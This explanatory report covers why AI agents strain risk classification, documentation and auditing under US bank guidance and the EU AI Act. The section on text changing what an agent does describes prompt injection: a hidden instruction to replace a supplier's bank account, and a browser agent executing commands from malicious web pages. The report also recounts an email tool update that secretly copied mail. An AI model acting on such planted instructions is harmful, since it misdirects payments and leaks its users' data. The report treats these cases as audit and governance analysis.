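# Why AI agents are harder to classify, document and audit than conventional machine-learning models

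## What classification, documentation and auditing assume about a system

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools such as a web search, a database query or a payment, with limited human involvement. Companies now run agents that answer customers, screen job applicants, write code and process invoices. Before an organisation trusts any machine-learning system with such work, it normally classifies the system by how much harm a failure could cause, documents what it is and how people should use it, and has someone audit it against stated criteria. Banks, regulators and standards bodies developed these methods mostly on models that take in a row of data and return a prediction. The methods fit agents less well, largely because of what they assume about the system being assessed.

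### Models, AI systems and agents

A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. A language model, for instance, takes in text and returns text, but cannot open a file or send an email by itself. (Banks use the word more broadly, for any complex statistical method that turns data into estimates, so a credit-scoring model may be much simpler than a neural network.) An AI system is a model together with the software that lets people or other programs use it.

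Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that can have "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Such a system has objectives, whether stated or not, and infers from its input what output to produce. The output may be a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision, and it can affect the physical world or a digital one. Because adaptiveness is something a system "may" exhibit, the definition covers both systems whose behaviour never changes after release and systems that adapt continually. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) advise against applying the definition mechanically and recommend considering each system's own characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, since only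 the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on its help site, the European Commission reasons that the existing rules for AI systems and models already cover agents, because an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

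*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents by five features of how they work: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself (by sending an email or making a payment, for example), and adjusts its plan in light of the results. The paper treats tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Agents range from those that need a person to confirm every action to those that need no confirmation.

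These features come together in a loop run by the scaffold, the software around the model that passes it information and carries out its tool calls. Suppose an office agent has access to a mailbox, the company's files and a payment service, and an employee asks it to pay the invoices that arrived this week.

1. The scaffold assembles the context, meaning everything the model receives at that step. At the start this is the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each tool.
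2. The model processes the context and returns text. The text is either a final answer or a request for a tool call with the details filled in, such as a search of the mailbox for invoices since Monday.
3. The scaffold checks that the agent has permission for the call, in some products asks a person to approve it, and then carries it out.
4. The scaffold adds the result, say eleven emails with attachments, to the context.
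5. The model runs again on the longer context. This time it may request a search for the purchase order that matches the first invoice, and some passes later a payment. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or spending.

The model's parameters can stay the same throughout, but the context grows with every pass because each result is added to the input for the next action. Nobody writes the sequence of calls in advance. An email from an unknown supplier enters the same input as the employer's instructions, so the agent's runtime boundary, meaning the things that shape a payment, includes the mail and the files as well as the model.

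A credit-scoring model, by contrast, takes a fixed list of facts about a loan applicant, such as income, debts and past payments, and returns an estimate of the chance of default. The model calls no tools, and nothing happens to the applicant until a loan officer reads the estimate and makes a decision.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses nearly the same pair of systems. It treats being an agent as a matter of degree, measured on four dimensions: how loosely the system's objective is specified, how directly it affects the world, how goal-directed it is, and how far ahead it plans. A procurement agent that reads and matches invoices and raises exceptions without intervening approval rates high on all four. A classifier that scores an application for a human to decide rates low and, in the paper's view, needs only a conventional model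 audit. The office agent in this report goes further than the procurement agent because it also makes payments.

### What each practice produces

Risk classification gives a system a label that determines how much further work it needs. US banks can follow the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks. A bank judges a model's materiality by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's business decisions depend on the model's output. The bank may do little more with an immaterial model than keep it on a list and watch whether its use grows, while a material model calls for stricter oversight. Inside a bank, risk managers are the main users of this rating. Classification under the AI Act has a wider audience.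 The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are addressed to the companies that supply and use AI systems and to the national authorities that police the market.

Documentation is for people who did not build the system. A loan officer needs to know what a model's score means and when not to rely on it. New staff need enough information to keep the model running after its developers leave, and an examiner needs a description to compare with the running model. Documentation includes a technical description, instructions for use, an entry in the organisation's inventory and, for many AI products, a published summary called a model card or system card.

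An audit produces findings backed by evidence that others can check. The bank regulators distinguish validation from internal audit. Validation examines whether a model's design is sound, whether the model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Internal audit generally examines whether the bank's practices for managing models, including validation, are rigorous and effective. The regulators also want "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. Senior managers and supervisors then use the findings to decide whether a model can go into use, can stay in use or needs repair.

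Classification, documentation and auditing depend on one another. Whoever classifies a system's risk takes its purpose from the documentation, and the risk class determines how deep the audit goes. The auditor then checks the system against its documentation. If the documentation no longer matches the running system, the risk class and the audit findings don't describe that system either.

### Four assumptions, and where the credit model strains them

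Classification, documentation and auditing all assume that a system is a fixed artefact, that it has a stated purpose, that test conditions resemble use, and that somebody identifiable is responsible for it. The bank guidance illustrates these assumptions well because credit scoring has been supervised for so long. The OCC had examination guidance on credit-scoring models as early as 1997 and withdrew it only in April 2026, through *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the joint guidance.

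Banks generally validate a model before first using it, although the regulators allow a bank with an urgent need to use one before validation is complete, provided it takes extra care over the model's limitations and puts suitable controls in place. Validating first makes sense only if the bank then runs the same system that the validators examined. This is easy to arrange for a credit model, because its parameters sit in a file with a version number, and the same facts about an applicant give the same score in March as in January. The regulators expect performance to deteriorate, and they expect banks to consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model when it does. But somebody orders each recalibration, and it has a date, so the bank can validate the new version.

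In the regulators' account, sound development usually begins with a clear statement of purpose, which then guides the choice of data, methods and tests. A bank might build a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within two years. Later, a manager might use the score to set credit card limits or to decide on loans to small firms. The regulators note that such extensions add uncertainty and risk, and that even a sound model can be high-risk if people misapply it. They call for more analysis of the new use, which is workable because the credit model cannot be put to a new use unless a person decides to do so.

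Developers test the model on past loans held back from the training data (out-of-sample testing) or on loans from a later period (out-of-time testing). Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what borrowers actually did. These checks assume that future applicants will be much like past ones, but clients, products and markets change, and a test on loans from a boom gives little evidence of how the model will perform in a recession. Monitoring alone also can't show how rejected applicants would have done, because the bank sees repayments only from people to whom it lent. Still, the model has few inputs and its output is one number, so testers can at least map the range of cases they have covered.

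Responsibility is hardest to assign when the bank buys its model. The regulators call for named individuals to be responsible for key activities, from development through to monitoring. The bank can easily name them for a credit model it built itself, but a vendor may keep its code, data or methodology secret. The same principles still apply, and the bank remains answerable for the model even if it cannot fully inspect it. The regulators expect the bank to understand the model as well as it can, validate it and keep comparing its output with real results.

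None of the four assumptions is strictly true even of a credit model. They hold well enough because the departures are mostly slow, and people either decide on them or can notice them in time to reassess. With the office agent, comparable changes can happen within a single run without anyone ordering them. Nannini and colleagues, reviewing legal scholarship on the AI Act, report a similar view among scholars that the Act's assumptions of "discrete technical artifacts, static risk profiles, fixed actor roles" are harder to sustain when systems adapt, delegate and act through chains of tools. They themselves hold that the Act covers agents in principle and that the practical work of applying it remains to be done.

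A footnote to the American bank regulators' April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but tells banks to let their general risk management determine suitable controls. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners whose title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. It instructs examiners not to treat generative and agentic AI as a separate category of risk, and suggests that classification may depend more on consequences and human oversight than on technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

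The framework creates no binding requirements for banks. As the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, some principles from model risk management remain instructive, but banks may need to adapt how often and how independently they apply them, given how fast these systems change and how much their output varies. The framework is evidence that at least one experienced supervisor thinks the old methods can be adapted, but it is a month old and does not yet show that they can.

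### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act turns the same four assumptions into law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service with later updates, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products, like the large language model inside the office agent. If different companies supply the model and build the agent, each has its own duties.

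The main roles for AI systems are provider and deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

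The Act sorts AI systems into four risk classes. It prohibits some practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency from certain others (a chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine), and leaves the rest largely alone. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a machine or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, point 5(b) of that annex covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection. Annex III therefore covers the credit model. It does not list paying invoices, and the office agent's class depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which its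 provider offers it.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether the system meets the Act's requirements for its class. Some assessments involve a notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to test and certify. Deployers have lighter duties, which AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* summarises as correct use, human oversight, monitoring and, in certain cases, transparency towards the people affected.

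Article 3 also covers what happens after release. It defines a "substantial modification" to a released system, a provider's monitoring of a system already on the market, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. But the starting point is still an assessment of one system, for one intended purpose, before release.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Providers who comply with harmonised standards, the official technical specifications for meeting the Act's requirements, benefit from a presumption that they comply with the law, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Partly for this reason the EU postponed the rules through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),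 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as amended:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the definitions, and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins for the rules in application |
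| 2 December 2026 | Added prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I |

As of December 2026, the Act has not yet required any provider to put a credit-scoring system or an agent through a conformity assessment. Arguments about how agents will fare under the high-risk rules rest on the Act's text, draft guidance and commentary.

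## What belongs to an agent while it is running

Anyone who assesses a system has to decide what counts as part of it. This is easy for the credit model, because its parameters, its list of inputs and the code that joins them can be kept in one folder under one version number. The office agent can't be collected this way, because its model may run on one company's computers and its payment tool on another's, and the text that prompts a payment may have come from a stranger that morning.

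### The configuration and three ways to draw the line

An agent's configuration at time t is the list of components in place at that moment:

C(t) = (M, I, S, T, P, K, D, A)

| Symbol | Component | In the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| M | Model version | A language model that the provider rents from an AI company |
| I | Instructions | The employer's standing orders and today's request |
| S | Scaffold | The program that runs the loop and enforces limits on steps and spending |
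| T | Tools | Twelve functions, from searching mail to making a payment |
| P | Permissions | Which mailboxes and folders it may open, and how much it may pay without approval |
| K | Memory | Notes from earlier runs, such as which supplier bills in dollars |
| D | Data sources | Mail, files, the purchase-order database, public web pages |
| A | Other agents | An outside firm's agent that checks whether a supplier really exists |

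The context is not on the list because the scaffold assembles it from the other components. Any of the eight components can change during a run, so a full description of the run needs a series of configurations, C(0), C(1) and so on.

The runtime boundary is the line around everything that shapes or carries out an agent's actions during a particular run. In practice people draw it in three different places:

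- The shipped boundary encloses what the provider delivered.
- The reachable boundary encloses everything that the agent could call, read, receive text from or hand work to at time t, given its permissions.
- The used boundary encloses what did shape or carry out an action in one run.

Only the used boundary strictly fits the definition, and nobody can draw it until the run is over. Until then, the reachable boundary is an upper limit, because an agent cannot use anything at a given step that it cannot reach at that step. The shipped boundary is not an upper limit, because the customer can switch off parts of the product and connect others that the provider doesn't know about.

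Suppose the office agent's shipped boundary contains what its provider delivered: a scaffold, a default model, an instruction template and twelve tools. The tools let the agent search, read and send mail; search, read and write files; look up purchase orders and suppliers; convert currencies; fetch web pages; read the calendar; and make payments. The customer then connects two mailboxes and the shared files, and lets the agent pay up to €5,000 without approval. The reachable boundary now includes any message that anyone sends to those mailboxes and most of the public web.

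On Monday the agent handles one invoice with six tool calls. It searches the mail, reads a message, looks up the purchase order, looks up the supplier, converts dollars to euros and pays. The used boundary for that run contains the model version, the instructions, the scaffold, the six tools it called, the records they returned, and the email. It also contains the descriptions of the six other tools, which the agent never called, because they were in the context each time the model made a choice.

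Commercial products normally have a gap between the shipped and reachable boundaries. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, controls the orchestration of its Breeze agents but relies on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to the customer. The index calls the result a joint product in which neither side fully controls the other's contribution or can inspect it. All the companies have limited control over outside tools.

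A model inventory, such as a bank keeps, records inputs, outputs and validation status as fixed attributes. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) argues that for an agent these depend on runtime state. It proposes having software scan each agent's configuration files for the model version, the registered tools, a fingerprint of the instructions and the declared dependencies on other systems. Such a scan would capture most of C(t) at the start of a run, but it would miss the email.

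Where a system's boundary is drawn has practical consequences. appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* gives the example of a recruitment platform with four AI features from several suppliers, including an assistant that the employer built itself. Treating the whole platform as one system could impose strict duties on a harmless dashboard, while treating each feature as a separate system could hide the fact that together they select job applicants. The institute treats responsibility for each part as a separate question, which depends on legal roles along the supply chain.

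### How an agent finds its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 supported it. In July 2026, its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The protocol distinguishes a host, which is the AI application itself, from a server, which is a program that offers tools. The server may run on the user's own machine or on the tool operator's. Inside the host, a component called a client handles the connection to each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* sets out the exchange:

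1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns the list. Each entry gives a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a specification of the inputs it accepts.
3. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and makes the registry available to the model.
4. When the model requests a tool, the host passes the call to the right server, which runs the function and returns the result.

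A tool's description is documentation for developers and also part of the model's input. If an operator changes the description from "look up a supplier" to "always use this before any payment", the agent may behave differently even though the code has not changed.

Servers can also add tools to the list during a run. In *MCP*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, one contributor describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user logs in, then add that user's tools, and others that inspect a project and add tools to suit it. The thread is a complaint that the editor ignored notices of these changes, which left the model working from the old list. A revision of the protocol dated 28 July 2026 makes lists somewhat steadier. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, lists no longer vary between connections, each list includes a hint about how long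 it stays fresh, and a client receives notices of changes only if it has requested them. A client that relies on a stored list avoids needless requests, but it may temporarily give the model an outdated description of a tool that the tool's operator has changed.

A tool's operator can change the tool in several ways without any action by the agent's owner. If the tool runs on a remote server, the operator can replace the code, and the next call runs the new version under the old name. If the operator edits a description or adds a tool, the client receives the change the next time it fetches the list of tools. A tool that runs on the customer's machine changes when the machine installs an update, which many set-ups do automatically.

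The publisher of the email tool postmark-mcp released 15 versions that worked as advertised. BeyondMachines reports that version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that the tool was downloaded 1,500 times a week. Koi Security, the firm that found the added line, says an AI assistant could not detect the copy because each call still returned a success. An assessor who had examined an agent with version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, and the update could then have been installed without any change to the agent's model, instructions or list of tools.

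Malice on this scale is rare in the available data, but servers often change after publication. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official public registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the change was silent: the identifiers stayed the same while the description or network address changed. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, but 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol did not notify installed clients. Kraishan considers most of the moves routine migrations, but adds that neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover.

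*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports less change in the same registry. Over 89 days from April to July 2026, about three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and only 3.3% changed their description. The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest, because Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers that had published only one version. The 4,547 servers behind that figure make up 21% of the whole registry, and Bharti found that 19% changed over 89 days, though the periods and the definitions of a change differ. An owner who picks a dozen stable servers might therefore see no change for months.

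Both studies probably understate change in one respect, because neither observed the live tools. The registry does not record tool definitions, so a line of code like the one in postmark-mcp would appear there at most as a new version number. A client also cannot rely on what a server reports about itself. The Model Context Protocol reference for Python developers describes a server's stated identity as unverified, fit for display and debugging but not for security decisions.

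An agent may even choose a server that nobody at the company has heard of. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, describes agents that search a registry in the middle of a task and connect to a server they find there. The user then has no basis for trusting the server, which has no prior relationship with the agent. South recommends that the agent pause and ask for approval on a device the user trusts. If an agent can connect to servers this way, its reachable boundary includes the whole registry.

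### How a task passes to another agent

Unlike a tool, which performs a function when called, another agent can receive a goal and work out for itself how to reach it. The main open standard for such handovers is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. Use in finished products lagged behind at first. Staufer and colleagues found that six of their 30 agents supported it, and all six were enterprise platforms.

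Suppose the office agent receives an invoice from an unknown supplier and wants an outside firm's agent to check that the supplier exists.

1. The office agent fetches the other agent's card, a file at a fixed web address that lists its skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
2. It sends a message with the request and whatever material the check needs, such as the supplier's name, tax number and the invoice itself.
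3. The other agent either answers directly or opens a task with its own identifier. The task moves through defined states: it may be working, waiting for more input, waiting for authorisation, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
4. When the work is complete, the other agent returns an artifact, for instance a short report, and the office agent's scaffold adds it to the context.

Ghumare explains that the protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the office agent gets a card, a task number and a series of states, but cannot see the receiving agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The receiving agent may also call its own MCP servers or hand part of the check to a third agent. All of these shape the report, and through it the payment, so they lie inside the used boundary of the office agent's run. The office agent's owner can name only the agent at the address on the card.

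The opacity lets two companies cooperate without showing each other their software, as companies do when one hires another. But the invoice has left the first company, and the second agent may keep it in memory for later runs unrelated to the first customer.

Permissions are harder to pass on than data. In many products today, an agent acts with the user's own login, so outside services cannot distinguish the agent from the person. South's report recommends delegated authority instead, where the agent presents an access token, a digital pass that names both the agent and the user who authorized it. When the office agent, which may read all supplier records and pay €5,000, hands over the supplier check, it should also narrow the token's permissions, because the checking agent only needs to read one record.

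The report describes two ways to narrow the permission. The office agent can ask a central authorisation server for a weaker token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay at each handover. Or it can use a token format that lets any holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. This is faster and suits loose networks of agents, but it makes permission hard to withdraw. If the user cancels the office agent's access, no clear mechanism immediately cancels tokens that other agents have already passed along. South called this problem largely unsolved in October 2025, with several standards under development. Until one of them is in general use, part of the reachable boundary can remain in place after the owner tries to shrink it.

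### How text changes what the agent does next

Most of what enters the boundary during a run is text. If the purchase order shows a lower price than the invoice, the office agent may write to the supplier instead of paying. The customer wants this behaviour, and it means that a database record has determined which tool the agent used next. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, notes that this effect also carries errors forward. A biased search result at one step can shape later tool calls in ways that are hard to trace to a single component.

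Memory extends this effect across runs. For example, an agent might read on a supplier's website on Monday that the supplier has changed banks, and save a note of the new account. On Friday, in a separate run that opens no web page, it reads the note and pays into that account. Monday's web page belongs to the used boundary of Friday's run, even though the page may no longer exist by then.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in material that an agent will read, in the hope that the model will act on it. For example, a criminal could add a sentence to a page, in white letters on a white background, instructing any software that processes invoices to replace the supplier's account number. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found vulnerabilities of this type in Perplexity's browser agent Comet. The agent could execute text on a malicious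 web page as a command, and specially built web addresses could extract data from services that the user had connected. Comet is among the most autonomous agents in the index and works without approval steps once the user has given it a task.

Prompt injection exploits the owner's mistake about where the boundary lies. The owner thinks of web pages as data and standing orders as instructions, and would control the two differently. The model receives both as text in a single input. The scaffold can mark a page as untrusted, but the mark is also text, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to follow it. Anyone who can get text into the agent's input may therefore help direct it, even with no contract, account or legal role in the system.

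The evidence on how often this happens is thin. Two of the five browser agents in the index had documented vulnerabilities, and only seven of the 30 agents had published defences. Kraishan's scanner searched the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers in the MCP registry for hidden instructions and found none, although researchers have demonstrated that the attack works. The scanner detects only openly worded attacks, and it did not cover web pages or email, which are easier for an outsider to write. The result still suggests that owners currently face more risk from ordinary faults in tools than from hidden instructions in tool descriptions. One such fault is missing authentication, which Kraishan estimates affects nearly 7% of servers, after correcting for false alarms.

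### Counting the possible sequences

A small calculation gives an idea of how many routes an agent could take through its tools. With 12 tools and six steps, one call at each step, any order and repeats allowed, the number of ordered sequences is

12⁶ = 2,985,984.

If the operator of a connected server adds one tool, the number becomes

13⁶ = 4,826,809.

Adding a 13th tool increases the number of tools by about 8% and the number of possible sequences by about 62%. That is some 1.84 million more sequences, each with at least one call to the new tool. If a run can also stop early, the count for 12 tools rises only to about 3.26 million, because the longest sequences make up most of the total.

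The count includes "make a payment" as a single item, whether the payment is €40 to a known supplier or €4,900 to a criminal. It also leaves out the contents of emails and web pages, the state of the memory, calls that run in parallel, everything another agent does after a handover, and any change in what a tool does from one day to the next. If any of this were included, there would be no sensible total.

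Nearly three million is far too high an estimate of the number of sequences the office agent will follow in practice. It includes unlikely sequences such as six payments in a row or six looks at the calendar. The agent cannot look up the right purchase order before it has found the invoice, and permissions rule out some calls altogether. The model also strongly favours a few routes for a familiar task. If only three tools make sense at each step, the number falls to 3⁶ = 729, and many of those sequences differ only in whether the agent checked the supplier before or after the exchange rate. The order may not matter at all for the used boundary. Six calls can use between one and six different tools, which gives 2,509 possible sets from 12 tools and 4,095 from 13.

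The calculation shows that an assessor cannot list every route in advance and check each one, and that a small change in the list of tools greatly changes the set of possible routes. It does not show that agents are too varied to assess, just as the number of legal chess positions does not show that nobody can judge a chess player. Unusual routes deserve more attention than their frequency alone would justify, because an attacker or a misread document can push the agent onto one.

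### Three hard cases

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows why the model in use may need to be identified for each step. Its safeguards sent requests flagged for cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out a passage in the 319-page system card stating that Anthropic would, without telling the user, limit the model's effectiveness for requests about developing frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the covert part of the policy after researchers protested. These requests would then also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer (2026).

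Under the definition, both models are within the shipped and reachable boundaries. The used boundary contains the model that answered at each step and the safeguard that selected it. An agent built on Fable 5 could therefore use two models in one run, perhaps because an email in the mailbox discussed a software vulnerability. With the visible fallback, the agent's owner can find out which model handled each step. Under the original policy, the owner could have correctly recorded the product name, version and date without knowing that some answers came from a deliberately weakened system.

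A tool run by another firm belongs inside the agent's boundary if it carries out the agent's action. The payment service qualifies because it turns the office agent's request into a transfer. The boundary should include a tool's inner workings as well as its name and description, because the line of code that added a hidden copy in postmark-mcp changed what sending an email did. The supplier's bank receives the money after the action is complete, so it stays outside unless it sends back something, such as a rejection notice, that enters the context and shapes a later step. Under this rule, the owner must list the payment service despite having no way to see inside it.

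A person who approves a payment could have stopped it, so the approval shapes the action. The approval and whatever the person saw when giving it therefore lie inside the used boundary. Approval requirements differ widely between products. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. An MCP server can also interrupt a call to ask the user a question, such as whether to delete data. Under the July 2026 revision, the server no longer needs an open connection to do this. It returns the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

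Jenkins and colleagues list what an overseer needs to be effective: the power to intervene, enough information, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. They warn that a supervisor may see only the final output, when the decisive event was an earlier tool call or a delegated task. If the office agent shows a manager "Pay €4,200 to Harlow Ltd?" but omits that the account number came from a web page, the manager's approval is inside the boundary but can do little about the error. South's report adds that people who receive too many prompts begin to approve them by reflex. Including the human in the boundary therefore records who took part in the action, but assessing the quality of the oversight requires separate evidence.

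### What ordinary software and static models already share

A software engineer could object that none of this is new. Programs have long depended on packages that other people maintain and services that other companies run. Kraishan's comparison with npm, PyPI and Maven, the main package registries for JavaScript, Python and Java, supports this objection. Earlier research on these registries found that new releases broke programs despite version numbers that indicated compatibility, and that attackers took over maintainers' accounts to publish malicious updates. The postmark-mcp tool was itself an npm package, and its publisher used the old method of building trust with harmless versions before adding a harmful one. Package registries responded by preventing changes to published versions and recording where packages came from. These measures would also help with MCP servers, and Kraishan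 recommends them.

A statistician could also object that static models have always encountered data their developers did not foresee, as the credit model does in a recession. To that extent, an agent that receives an unfamiliar invoice faces the same problem as a static model.

Both objections are right that changing dependencies, outside services and unfamiliar inputs predate agents, as do methods for dealing with them. But an agent also selects its own components during a task, which is new. In an ordinary accounting program, a programmer decided in advance that the program would call the exchange-rate service after reading the invoice, and anyone with the code can find the line that does this. Strange data may lead the credit model to a bad estimate, but they cannot make it consult another database or send an email. The office agent's next component depends on how the model responds to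 the text so far, some of which may come from outsiders. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj list "self-directed tool invocation" among the causes that set agents apart, along with delegation and changes by outside suppliers.

Even this difference is one of degree, since a web browser runs code from whatever page the user opens, and large computer systems often choose among available services while they run. But programmers write explicit rules for those selections, which they can restrict and test. An agent's selections depend on the learned behaviour of a model that reads ordinary language, and they can differ between two runs from the same starting point.

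How much the difference matters in practice also depends on the product. An owner can give the office agent a fixed list of tools in fixed versions, bar it from the web and from other agents, and allow payments only to accounts already on file. The agent would still choose the order of its tool calls, and suppliers' emails would still influence that choice, but its reachable boundary would include hardly more items than the dependency list of an ordinary accounting program. By contrast, nobody can list everything within the reachable boundary of a general-purpose agent with a browser, a memory and a payment card.

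## Classifying an agent by its intended purpose

Article 6 of the AI Act classifies a system by what its provider intends people to use it for, regardless of how it works internally. The provider of a general-purpose agent therefore does not have to list everything the agent can reach, which would be impossible, but still has to determine what the agent is for.

### How the Act sorts systems by use

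Annex III covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and lists particular uses within each. The list is closed, and the Commission can change it only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Regulated products follow a separate route to the high-risk class, where purpose also matters. Under a recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component that only automates something or makes it more convenient has no such function.

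An agent that screens CVs and an agent that summarises meetings can share a model, a scaffold and the loop that joins them. Nannini and colleagues use this pair to show how much the legal consequences can still differ. Recruitment appears in point 4(a) of Annex III, so the CV agent needs a conformity assessment and its provider must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider of the meeting agent has only the transparency duties of Article 50. The difference makes sense because a colleague can correct an error in the minutes, but an applicant whom the agent leaves off a shortlist may never find out why.

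A single line of instructions can separate the two uses. A manager might, for example, have the meeting agent summarise job interviews. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission writes that tools which only present facts about a candidate may fall outside point 4(a). An assessment of the candidate's suitability falls inside if it appreciably influences the process, even when a person makes the final decision. A summary of what the candidate said about her last job is therefore probably exempt, but one that adds how well she would fit the team is not.

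Another of the Commission's examples is a system that drafts job descriptions. The system is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications, but high-risk if it works out the necessary qualifications itself, because qualifications determine who can apply. An agent given a vague request might well work out the qualifications without being asked.

The exemption for the simpler drafting system comes from Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, under the supervision of national authorities. A system cannot qualify if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance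 at work.

Adding a human approver does not lower an agent's risk class. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and it treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the high-risk class. Involvement can only help to show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. The American OCC, by contrast, suggests in its November framework that oversight can affect how a bank classifies an agent.

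### The argument that purpose fails for agents

The objection to classifying agents this way runs as follows:

1. A system's class follows from its intended purpose.
2. The provider fixes the intended purpose before release.
3. The user of a general agent sets its task while it is running.
4. Therefore nobody can know the class of a general agent in advance.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the general-purpose design of agents makes their context of use hard to determine beforehand, so systems with a large effect on the world could escape the Act's main duties. Gardhouse and Oueslati work at The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, and Kolt is a law professor.

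An agent's class under the Act depends almost entirely on its intended purpose. The European Commission calls intended purpose the only relevant determinant for Annex III, although the entries on remote biometric identification and emergency calls do not use the phrase "intended to be used". Some of the Act's other rules apply even to agents that are not high-risk. Among these rules, the Commission singles out the prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities on its help page about agents, and these may require safeguards in an agent's design.

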